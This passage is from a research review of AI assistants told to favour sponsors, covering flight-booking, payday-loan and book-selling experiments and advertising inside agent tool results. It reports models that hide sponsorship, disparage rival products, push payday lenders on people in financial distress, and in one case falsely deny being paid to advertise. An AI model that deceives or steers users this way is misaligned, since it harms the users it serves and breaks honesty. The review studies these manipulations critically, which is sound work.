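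A modest effect could therefore have gone unnoticed, especially since only 12% of the workers surveyed in 2024 used generative AI in their jobs. The survey also included a question about whether technology had created new tasks, but none about what those tasks were. A shop manager who began spending twice as long on selling might have answered no, because selling was already part of the job.

### Counting persuasion across the workforce

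Even if one office spends its freed time on checking, the economy could still be moving toward persuasion if persuasive occupations were growing faster than others. The best-known estimate of persuasion's share of the economy comes from *One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion* (1995), by the economists McCloskey and Klamer. They went through the list of American occupations, guessed how much of the work in each was persuasion, and added up the results. Antioch (2013) repeated the exercise with newer data in *Persuasion Is Now 30 Per Cent of US GDP*, which the Australian Treasury published.

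Both estimates use a broad definition of persuasion that includes the work of lawyers and teachers as well as salespeople. This is reasonable, since a lawyer tries to change a judge's mind and a teacher may have to convince a class that a proof is correct, but neither is selling anything. The shares are also guesses, and different guesses would give a different total.

Persuasion can grow under this definition even as sales jobs disappear. Suppose that in an economy of 1,000 workers, salespeople spend 75% of their time persuading, lawyers, teachers and managers spend 50%, and everyone else spends none.

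| Occupation | Workers, first year | Workers, later year | Persuasion, first year (full-time jobs) | Persuasion, later year (full-time jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | 100 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Lawyers, teachers and managers | 250 | 300 | 125 | 150 |
| Everyone else | 650 | 620 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 210 |

Persuasion grows from 20% to 21% of all work even though a fifth of the sales jobs have gone. Each teacher and lawyer spends as much of the day persuading as before, so the increase comes entirely from there being more of them. It would look the same whether the cause was automation, more pupils or more lawsuits. A rise in persuasion's share of the economy from a quarter to 30% is therefore little evidence that partial automation leaves people with more persuading to do.

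In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012. But the measure of social skill combines persuasion with negotiation, coordination and reading other people's reactions, so it doesn't show how much of the growth involved persuasion. Deming explains the growth in terms of teamwork, because people who work well together can divide tasks more easily and each concentrate on what they do best. An employer might value these skills in a nurse or an engineer who never sells anything.

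### The decline in sales jobs

In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) report that American retail sales employment fell by 25% in a decade, probably because online shopping improved. Marginal Revolution's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, quotes a loss of 850,000 retail sales workers between 2013 and 2023. The 25% is probably the fall in retail sales as a share of all jobs, because 850,000 is a quarter of only 3.4 million workers, and American shops employed more sales staff than that.

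Data over a longer period do not show a general move into selling either. A Harvard Gazette (2025) chart of employment since 1880, based on the same research, shows professional jobs growing almost steadily while sales jobs changed much less. The earlier version, *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), found that the mix of occupations changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any previous period it measured. Computers and the internet spread through offices in those years, so if automation usually pushed people into sales occupations, some sign of it should have appeared then.

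The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the decline to continue, with fewer jobs in sales occupations in 2034 than in 2024. It still expects about 1.8 million openings a year in these occupations, because employers will need to replace people who leave.

In its newest projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by 3.5%, or 5.9 million jobs, between 2025 and 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). It expects retail trade to lose about 27,500 jobs, or 0.2%, over the same period as more people shop online. A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) projected a larger fall of 1.2% between 2024 and 2034 and gave automation and mergers as further causes. Retail employment is an imperfect measure of sales work because it includes everyone who works for a retailer, such as shelf stockers, and leaves out people who sell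 houses or securities.

These figures are evidence against a general shift of workers into sales occupations, but they don't show that people are doing less persuading. The official sales category includes cashiers, who mostly scan goods and take payments. When a self-checkout replaces a cashier, the number of sales jobs falls but the amount of persuasion hardly changes. Low pay also suggests that much of the category is basic shop work. Median pay in sales occupations was $37,460 a year in May 2024, compared with $49,500 for all occupations.

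Online shopping also differs from partial automation of a sales job because it takes customers out of the shop, much as mobile banking took them out of the branch. Retailers still try to influence what people buy, but they can now do this partly through which products their websites show first.

Occupational statistics also miss changes within jobs. The Verizon employees who began selling during service calls would still count as customer service staff, so national sales employment would not have risen even if every phone company had done the same. Selling could therefore have become a larger part of other jobs while the number of sales jobs fell. Detecting this would require regular national data on how much time people in each occupation spend selling. None of the surveys of AI use described here measured that.

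AI may shrink sales occupations further by automating parts of selling. In their 2024 paper, Deming and colleagues suggested that pricing algorithms and automated scheduling could reduce employment in sales and administrative support. They expected firms to demand more from professionals and managers, because the need for good ideas and analysis may be almost unlimited. Workers whose routine tasks disappear may face pressure to produce more analysis rather than to sell.

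Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect sales jobs to change but not disappear. In Metaculus' *Services Sales Representatives*, forecaster Adonis da Silva argues that AI could automate much of the work of estate agents, insurance salespeople and securities agents because much of it is already digital. Da Silva expects people to keep more of the selling when the customer is a business or the price is high.

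## Language models told to favour a sponsor

Banks used targets and daily scorecards to make their staff sell, but a company that deploys an assistant may only have to add a sentence to its system prompt. Wu and colleagues gave 23 language models such a sentence in their flight-booking experiment. Most of the models usually recommended the sponsor's flight, which earned the site a commission but cost the traveller much more.

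### Seven conflicts and one flight

Wu and colleagues began with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers tell the truth, give as much information as the listener needs, stay relevant and express themselves clearly. They combined this with American rules on deceptive advertising and derived seven ways in which an assistant could put the company ahead of the user. It could:

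- recommend an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheaper one
- bring up a sponsor after the user has already chosen something else
- describe the sponsor's product with lies or flattery
- hide the fact that a recommendation is sponsored
- leave out a flaw, such as a high price
- send the user to a paid service for a task the assistant could do itself
- recommend a sponsored product that is likely to harm the user

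In the main experiment, a customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the researchers gave the model two flights with similar schedules. The ordinary flight cost between $500 and $699, and the sponsored one between $1,200 and $1,500. They drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the overall result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, apparent wealth of the customer, and whether the model reasoned before answering.

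The system prompt had three versions: an instruction to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights, an instruction to "try to guide customers towards purchasing" them, and a statement that company guidelines recommended favouring them. The wording made no statistically significant difference.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table gives results from all three of the paper's experiments for four of the most advanced models tested. Ranges cover different reasoning settings and types of customer.

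| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Brought up the sponsor after the customer chose another airline | 100% | 81–94% | 66–93% | 28–90% |
| Did not disclose the sponsorship when bringing it up | 35–38% | 81–99% | 65–74% | 95–100% |
| Promoted a study service after solving a maths problem | 47% | 0% | 39% | 25% |
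| Suggested a payday lender to someone short of money | over 60% | over 60% | over 60% | 0–1% |

No model did well on every test. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive sponsored flight the least often of the four models, at 28%, and nearly all of those recommendations came when it answered directly instead of reasoning first. It almost never suggested a payday lender, but it hardly ever told customers that an airline it had brought up was a sponsor.

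### Richer and poorer customers

The models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to customers who seemed rich and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Reasoning first widened the gap, raising the recommendation rate by 17.5 points for richer customers and lowering it by about 9 points for poorer ones, although the second change was not statistically significant.

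Some of this gap may reflect the customers' reasons for travelling rather than their incomes. The richer customers were surgeons, lawyers and executives who wanted to go to a concert, visit friends or take a holiday. The poorer ones worked in warehouses or fast food and had to deal with a landlord or a relative who needed care. A model might have suggested an expensive flight more readily for a holiday than for a family emergency.

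Wu and colleagues also ran a version that separates these explanations better, because it stated how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the site would earn, at 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. They then estimated how much each model's choice depended on the customer's costs and how much on the company's gains, using this formula:

P = σ(α + β × (c_n − c_s)/w + γ × r × c_s)

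P is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight. c_n and c_s are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. α is the model's general leaning toward the sponsor, β measures how strongly it responds to the customer's interests, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the company's.

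Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,350, the ordinary one costs $600 and the commission is 10%. The extra $750 would be 15% of the savings of a customer with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for one with $200,000. The company would earn $135 from either customer. A model that gives weight to customers' welfare should therefore recommend the sponsored flight less often to the customer with $5,000, and one that gives weight to the company's income should recommend it more often if the commission rises to 20%, which would earn the company $270.

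To compare the model's responses to the customer's burden and the company's commission, the researchers divided each quantity by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. When Llama-3.3 70B reasoned first, it had a β of 0.67 for the customer's burden and a γ of 0.23 for the commission. Its α was 0.51, which appears to be the probability of recommending the sponsor in an average case. That probability rises from 51% to 67% if the burden of the extra cost on the customer falls by one standard deviation, but only to 57% if the commission rises by one standard deviation.

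Most models likewise responded more consistently to the customer's finances than to the commission. This may be partly because models that nearly always recommended the sponsor could hardly do so more often. The formula also fits most models' recommendations only slightly better than a constant probability would, so its coefficients are rough estimates.

*Just Ask for a Table*, the replication of this work, shows the pattern more directly. It repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, running 100 trials for each combination of wealth and commission.

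| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most 5 percentage points, and usually by less, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. Most of that increase came between $500 and $5,000, as the customer became able to afford the sponsored flight. The model seems mainly to have avoided recommending tickets the customer could not buy. It still recommended that a customer with $5,000 spend more than a quarter of it on a flight when a similar one cost less than half as much.

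*Just Ask for a Table* presents its α for this model, 0.81, as a close match to the original 0.86, but the two numbers seem to be in different units. On the formula's scale, 0.81 corresponds to a probability of about 69%, whereas 0.86 appears to be a probability already. The replication therefore supports the finding about wealth and commission better than it supports the exact figure.

Unlike a Canadian mortgage specialist, who has a reason to push harder when the commission is higher, a model gets none of the commission, and the size of the payment hardly mattered in these experiments. Most of the effect came from the instruction to favour certain airlines, much as a manager's request might influence an employee on a flat wage.

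Some models recommended the sponsored flight to customers who could not afford it. They did so 21.4% of the time on average when customers could afford only the cheaper flight, and 31.5% of the time when customers could afford neither. Grok 4.1 Fast, when it reasoned before answering, recommended the sponsored flight to 93.3% of the poorer customers who could afford neither. A sensible salesperson would not do this, because customers are unlikely to buy a ticket they cannot afford, so the company gains little.

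### Interruptions and undisclosed sponsors

In the second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked to book with it. Every model still sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues count this as an obstruction because the customer had not asked for alternatives. They report rates of 28% and 50% for Claude 4.5 Opus in their text but between 56% and 90% in their detailed results, so the model's rate is uncertain.

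A suggestion of this kind does little harm if the customer can see that it costs twice as much, and most newer models gave the price. GPT-3.5 left the price out in 92% of cases where it mentioned the sponsor, and Qwen 3 Next in 24%, but the rate was close to zero for Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. The researchers found no false statements about cost, flight time or stops. In El and Zou's experiment, by contrast, training models to win sales made them misdescribe products slightly more often.

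The steering came through emphasis instead. Because the sponsors were random and the sponsored flight cost more, a fair adviser should have described that flight as the better one less than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast described it as better in about 95% of the cases where it mentioned the sponsor, and Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

Across all models, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsoring airline did not disclose the sponsorship. The system prompt contained no instruction to hide or disclose it. An operator could fix this fairly easily by requiring disclosure or adding an on-screen label.

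The exact rates in this experiment are less reliable than they look, because another language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies. *Just Ask for a Table* had three models judge the same 1,000 replies, and the resulting rates of undisclosed sponsorship were 5%, 33% and 34%. In one early run, the judge also had access to the reasoning that the tested model had written before its answer. It counted the word "sponsoring" in that reasoning as disclosure to the customer, which reduced the measured rate of concealment to 3%.

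Judges also disagreed about the simpler question of which flight a model had recommended. Their estimates of how often the models chose the sponsor ranged from 47% to 71%. The number of models that chose the sponsor more than half the time could therefore change with a different judge, although a difference as large as the one between Grok and Claude is unlikely to disappear.

### Study services and payday loans

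In the third experiment, a student asked for help with a maths problem that the models could solve. The system prompt named three study services as sponsors and instructed the model to promote them when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model tried to solve the problem rather than withholding help to send the student to a sponsor. Many then recommended a sponsor, even though the student no longer needed one. Reasoning often made these recommendations more common, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 13% to 74%.

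The same instruction had worse results when the sponsors were Advance America and SpeedyCash, which make very expensive short-term loans. The users needed money for things like rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin, and one had just gambled away their savings. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders in more than 60% of cases, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%.

The replication found similar results with other models. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and ten models with freely downloadable weights did so in 958 of 1,000. *Just Ask for a Table* counted any reply that named a lender or mentioned payday loans, even if it advised against them. A check of 30 replies suggested that outright warnings inflated the count by less than 2%. But a reply that suggested asking the landlord for more time and listed a payday loan as a last resort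 would count the same as one that recommended the loan first.

### Whether the models merely obeyed

The travel blog View from the Wing objects that the study only shows that language models follow instructions, which is desirable for safety. The researchers told the models to favour sponsors, so the results are not evidence that ChatGPT or Grok steers ordinary users toward sponsors.

The experiments measure what a model does once an operator asks it to sell, but they cannot show how many operators do so. Liu (2026) notes in *TourMart* that companies such as Booking and Expedia now offer conversational travel agents and earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines, but that nobody can currently measure whether a given agent favours those that pay higher commissions.

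Wu and colleagues respond to the first half of the objection that the models were free to decline. Some models often chose the cheaper flight, so the instruction alone cannot explain the results.

This reply is only partly convincing for the flight experiment. An employee whose manager said "try to guide customers towards purchasing" certain tickets would hardly see this as optional. Wu and colleagues also compared models with each other and report no trials without a sponsor, so their results don't show exactly how much effect the instruction had. The experiment does show that models differ greatly in how far they comply with the same request.

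The payday loan case is a better answer to the objection, because the system prompt called for promotion only when the model thought it necessary for the user's benefit. A model following that instruction carefully would usually suggest something cheaper first, and might never mention the sponsor. The models that promoted the lenders either misjudged the user's interests or ignored the condition.

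Another test is also evidence against simple obedience. The researchers added a sentence telling the models to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsor less often, though many did not stop. In most cases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended the sponsored flight more often, frequently more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often whether the added sentence favoured the customer or the company. Because the prompts now contained conflicting instructions, it is hard to know what a perfectly obedient model would have done, but these models were clearly not just following the last sentence.

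The conflict of interest would remain even if the model obeyed every instruction. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping agent secretly instructed in its system prompt to favour certain sellers, and concludes that it would be working for the company that deployed it and "not entirely for the user". It argues that such secret instructions may violate the loyalty the law expects of an agent. On this view, the operator is more at fault than the model, just as Wells Fargo's managers were more at fault than most of the bankers who tried to meet their targets.

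Because models differ in how readily they promote sponsors, a company that wants more sales can test several and deploy the one that does it most readily. A developer whose model refuses to promote sponsors may lose that customer but may gain others who worry about complaints or regulators.

### A request that restores the cheaper flight

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight experiment on the ten downloadable models and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials each. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight more often to richer customers, but the difference was statistically significant for only three.

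The researchers then added one of four short requests to the customer's message. These are the results for the downloadable models.

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Stop acting for the booking site and be my independent adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% |
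| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The request for a table reduced the rate to zero for both OpenAI models and to 1% or less for every downloadable model except IBM's granite-4.0-micro, which still chose the sponsor 8% of the time. These results hardly changed when a different model judged the replies.

The customer also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without the table, although the paper's title attributes most of the effect to the table. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a model will set aside the operator's preference when the user states a clear rule for choosing. Such a rule is easy to state when two flights differ mostly in price. Someone choosing a laptop or an insurance policy may not know what rule to give, and would have to rely on the assistant's judgement,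 which the sponsor wants to influence.

Changing the system prompt was less effective. Telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interests reduced its rate from 45% to 26%, compared with zero after the request for a table. The operator could instead have deleted the sentence about sponsors, which would require nothing from the customer.

*Just Ask for a Table* suggests teaching people to make such requests, and expects price-comparison sites to limit how much more sponsors can charge. These sites would help only if they were neutral, and View from the Wing points out that hotel booking sites already steer their customers. The paper makes an exception for harmful products. It did not test the four requests on payday loans, but argues that a person in financial distress cannot shop around, so the model itself has to refuse.

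### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the leading models that Wu and colleagues tested, including Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. The replication did not test the replacements either, and its two OpenAI models are older than GPT-5.1. Newer models will not necessarily treat customers better. More capable models favoured the sponsor less in the Claude and Gemini families, but more in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

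*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave a more recent model, GPT-6 Sol, a less obvious way to help a sponsor. The model asked a simulated shopper one question about their preferences. A separate recommender, which had no information about who the sponsor was, then used the answer to choose between two products.

The questions an assistant asks can determine which product a shopper buys. Suppose one pair of headphones is more comfortable, another blocks more noise, and both have the same battery life. An assistant told to favour the comfortable pair can ask whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about noise, but more about comfort than battery life, will truthfully answer "comfort" and may get the wrong headphones, even though the assistant hasn't lied either and its recommendation fits everything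 the shopper said.

When Li told GPT-6 Sol to remain helpful but said that the platform would benefit from one product, the recommendations did not change. In 39 of 40 cases, the model asked about both features on which the products differed. When Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the recommender chose the sponsored product 70% of the time, up from 40%. Twelve of the 40 choices became worse for the shopper and none became better.

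The result with the mild instruction is encouraging, but it does not show that GPT-6 Sol would recommend the cheaper flight. Li told the model only that the platform would benefit, whereas Wu and colleagues asked it to prioritise the sponsor. The cases were also few and artificial, with two products and three numerical features each. The result with the explicit instruction shows that an operator could influence a sale without changing the recommendation, which would make the influence harder for a customer or regulator to detect.

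### Advertisements aimed at agents

Sellers can also try to influence a shopping assistant that has no instruction to favour them, through the advertising it reads in search results and on product pages. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, in a simulated shop that placed sponsored products near the top of its search results. The model bought the best product every time without these placements, but only 63.3% of the time with them. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored position raised its purchases from 0 of 60 to 48 of 60.

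Other experiments have found that agents are less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored". *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these, including *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). The two findings are compatible if a place near the top of the list helps a product more than the label hurts it.

An agent's reaction to the label also depends on who it works for. In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied the party named as the agent's principal, the one whose interests it represents. According to the summary by Pouryousef and colleagues, agents still penalised sponsored items, but less so when told in the system prompt that they worked for a booking platform. This suggests that telling an assistant it represents a company may be enough to make it more tolerant of the company's sponsors, even without an instruction to sell,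 much as a bank employee may favour the bank's own products without a sales target.

Pouryousef and colleagues also looked for advertising that agents already encounter outside experiments. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a model to call outside tools such as a shop search or a hotel database. The tool runs on a server that sends text back to the model, and that text can include paid promotions. In November 2026 the researchers found 101,363 such servers that anyone could query, and sent test questions to those with suitable tools.

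Only 579 of the servers, or 0.57%, showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned advertisements in the tests. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not inspect almost 160,000 others that required a login. They identified 173 advertising networks that sell space in AI products, so advertising companies seem to be preparing for more advertising than there is now.

Most of what the researchers found was milder than the flight experiment. On about half of the 226 servers, the company running the server had inserted the advertisements itself, usually as affiliate links, which pay it a commission if someone buys. A server can add such a link to a result it would have returned anyway, so the commission need not change which results the agent sees. The researchers found only nine servers whose operators had added products because of sponsorship.

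However, only 9.3% of the advertisements had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% gave none of the information the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or why the advertisement was shown. Almost two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Labelling stayed the same when a question suggested that the user wanted to buy something, even though the advertisements themselves changed.

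On a website, a person can see an advertisement and its label together. Here the model reads both first and may mention the product but leave out the label. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but there is reason to expect it, because some models mentioned sponsored airlines without disclosing the sponsorship. ChatGPT avoids this problem for its own advertisements by showing them below the answer, separate from the model's text.

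The researchers propose that every paid result carry a standard tag listing the advertiser, why the result was selected and the link's real destination. The application could then show the tag to the user regardless of what the model wrote. This would work only if server operators declared their own advertisements, and most currently do not label them.

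## Shoppers advised by a chatbot with products to promote

Wu and colleagues wrote the customers' messages in the flight experiment, so it did not test whether real people would follow a model's recommendations. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 American e-book readers, each of whom chose a book to receive. When a chatbot tried to sell them particular books, 61% chose one of those books, and most did not notice any bias.

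### Five ways to offer a book

The researchers built a catalogue of 5,495 real books from lists of favourites on Goodreads. The books cost between $2.99 and $10, with an average of $7.40. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot to look for a book. The system secretly marked a random one in five of the books it showed them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and people choosing without any influence would pick one about 20% of the time.

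The first experiment, in January 2026, compared three groups. One used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. Another used a chatbot that put the sponsored book first but kept each book's original description. The third used a chatbot with the same layout that was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

The second experiment, in February, kept the instruction to persuade. One group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. For another group, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. Chatbot users in both experiments got one of five models at random, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models did not differ significantly in how well they sold products.

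| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and detection accuracy is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Most people scored zero, the score given to anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot without a label reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

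The most important comparison is between the neutral and persuasive chatbots, which differed only in the instruction to persuade. That instruction raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, changing the choice of nearly half of those who would otherwise have chosen something else. Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot raised the share by only 4 points, which could be chance. The risk to shoppers therefore came almost entirely from the operator's instructions rather than from the switch to conversation.

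Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the persuasive chatbot achieved nearly three times the search engine's rate. The search engine was easy to beat, because putting books at the top of the search results had almost no effect in this experiment. They also did not test a human bookseller or a well-written advertisement, so the result cannot show whether a chatbot sells books better than shop staff.

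### Talking down the other books

The researchers had three language models check every book description for eleven persuasion tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three found it. The persuasive chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book and for very few of the others. They were 65 percentage points more likely to link sponsored books to the reader's tastes than other books, and 43 points more likely to make flattering claims about their reputation that nobody could check against the catalogue. Provably false claims were rare, and their rates for sponsored and other books differed by 3 points.

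The chatbots also made the other books less appealing. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to an unsponsored book, and 42 points more likely to give it a flat, minimal description. These two tactics were the most strongly associated with participants choosing a sponsored book. Praise had no statistically significant association, but almost every sponsored book received it, so there was little variation to analyse.

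The researchers did not control which tactics the chatbots used, so these associations may partly reflect differences between readers. They also call for caution because *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found, across nine studies with 10,101 people, that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

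Chatbots that had to hide their intent treated the books more evenly. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the share of participants who noticed bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. But the chatbots also lost about 60% of their persuasive advantage over the neutral chatbot. On these figures, a seller would lose more than it gains by hiding the intent, unless being noticed has serious consequences, such as customers leaving or a regulator intervening.

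### A book or a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those who had been persuaded valued their books as much as those who had chosen freely.

Indifference could also explain the result. About two-thirds of participants gave up a book for a dollar, although the average book cost $7.40, so most people in every group seem to have cared little about their choice. The sponsored books were also as good as the others on average, so steered readers had no strong reason to like theirs less. Chatbot users enjoyed the experience more than search engine users, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

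The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by 1.2 points with the search engine, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

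The group that had seen labels identifying the sponsored books changed its mind as much as the groups that had not. Participants in the labelled group may not have realised that the chatbot had slanted its descriptions until they received the explanation. The explanation also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have made any recommendation look worse.

### Costly and harmful purchases

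Participants in the book experiments spent none of their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books online. Someone buying a $1,500 laptop would probably read reviews and compare prices, which would make a biased chatbot less effective. The 61% figure is therefore likely too high for expensive products that are easy to check. It may be more accurate for products such as insurance and pensions, which many people cannot judge without advice.

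The sponsored books were no worse than the others, so the experiments measured how far a chatbot can steer people but not how much harm this does. When the sponsored product costs twice as much, as in the flight experiment, some customers will notice the price and refuse, but they have no such warning when a product's flaw is hidden.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Those who talked to a manipulative agent were significantly more likely to move toward harmful options than those who talked to a neutral one. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found that effects differed between finance, health and public policy, and between countries. We therefore cannot use an experiment on American novel readers to estimate how many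 people would take out a payday loan on a chatbot's advice.

Real sponsors would target particular customers rather than choose them at random. A publisher would pay to reach people who already liked similar books, which would probably increase sales and could also make the recommendations more useful. A lender might look for people who urgently need money, and better targeting would make the harm worse.

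The persuasive chatbots also had explicit instructions to sell. Models often favour a sponsor even when an operator only encourages them to, but the 61% figure applies to shops that ask for active persuasion. Without those instructions, the chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same way.

### Advertisements in other conversations

People often use chatbots without planning to buy anything. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, tested product placement in tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. The 179 participants thought they were assessing a chatbot's personality. Some got ordinary answers, some got answers that mentioned products, and others got answers that mentioned products and had a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

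In the groups shown advertising, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertisements. Some thought the chatbot mentioned a company because it was popular, and others thought the links were sources. With GPT-4o, the more capable of the two models tested, people rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more helpful and credible than the version without any. Each group had only about 30 people, so this difference may be due to chance. Tang and colleagues did not measure purchases, so their experiment does not show whether product placement increases sales.

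Product placement can cause problems even if nobody buys the product. One participant asked for help with a cover letter and received one that promoted Canva, a design tool, in a passage about the applicant's hobbies. Another asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker when people have not asked about the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single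 open conversation moved it by 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments built around persuasive conversations probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation. Shopping is different because the customer starts the conversation and wants a recommendation. Someone who asks which laptop to buy is much like the people in the open conversation, even if the chatbot hides its motive. A brand name inserted into a meal plan is closer to the eight weeks of covert persuasion. The comparison suggests that hidden promotion works best when people are already deciding what to buy, but persuasion may affect purchases and political opinions differently.

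Tadepalli (2026) objects more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong persuasion found in studies has not appeared in the real world. Evidence that chatbots steer customers in real shops is also limited.

### Whether disclosure protects shoppers

Many advertising rules rely on disclosure because they assume that people can protect themselves once they know someone has paid for a recommendation. The book experiments give this assumption little support. With a label and a warning, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, although the margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 points. The two groups also took part in different experiments a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

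The chatbots' tactics may explain why the label had so little effect. A shopper who sees it learns that a book is sponsored, but not that the chatbot is finding fault with the other four. Some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A rule that requires labels on paid recommendations would not stop either practice.

Detection accuracy was only 35.1% in the labelled group, even though the answer was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected the labels with bias in the chatbot. If so, the figure understates how many people saw the labels, because some saw them but did not use them to judge the chatbot's advice.

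Users may not notice a less prominent label. In the product-placement experiment, about half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and no more than four clicked on it. About 18 participants instead asked the chatbot about the advertising, and many requested answers without it. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at granting such requests. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting users control advertisements through the conversation. In their presentation of *Ads That Talk Back*, they also argue for rules on advertising in sensitive areas such as health.

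People who notice that a chatbot is steering them may still follow it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked people to make a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to an assistant that favoured one of them. About 61% noticed the steering. Switching which product the assistant favoured would have changed the choice of roughly 36% of participants, and the effect remained significant among those who had noticed the steering.

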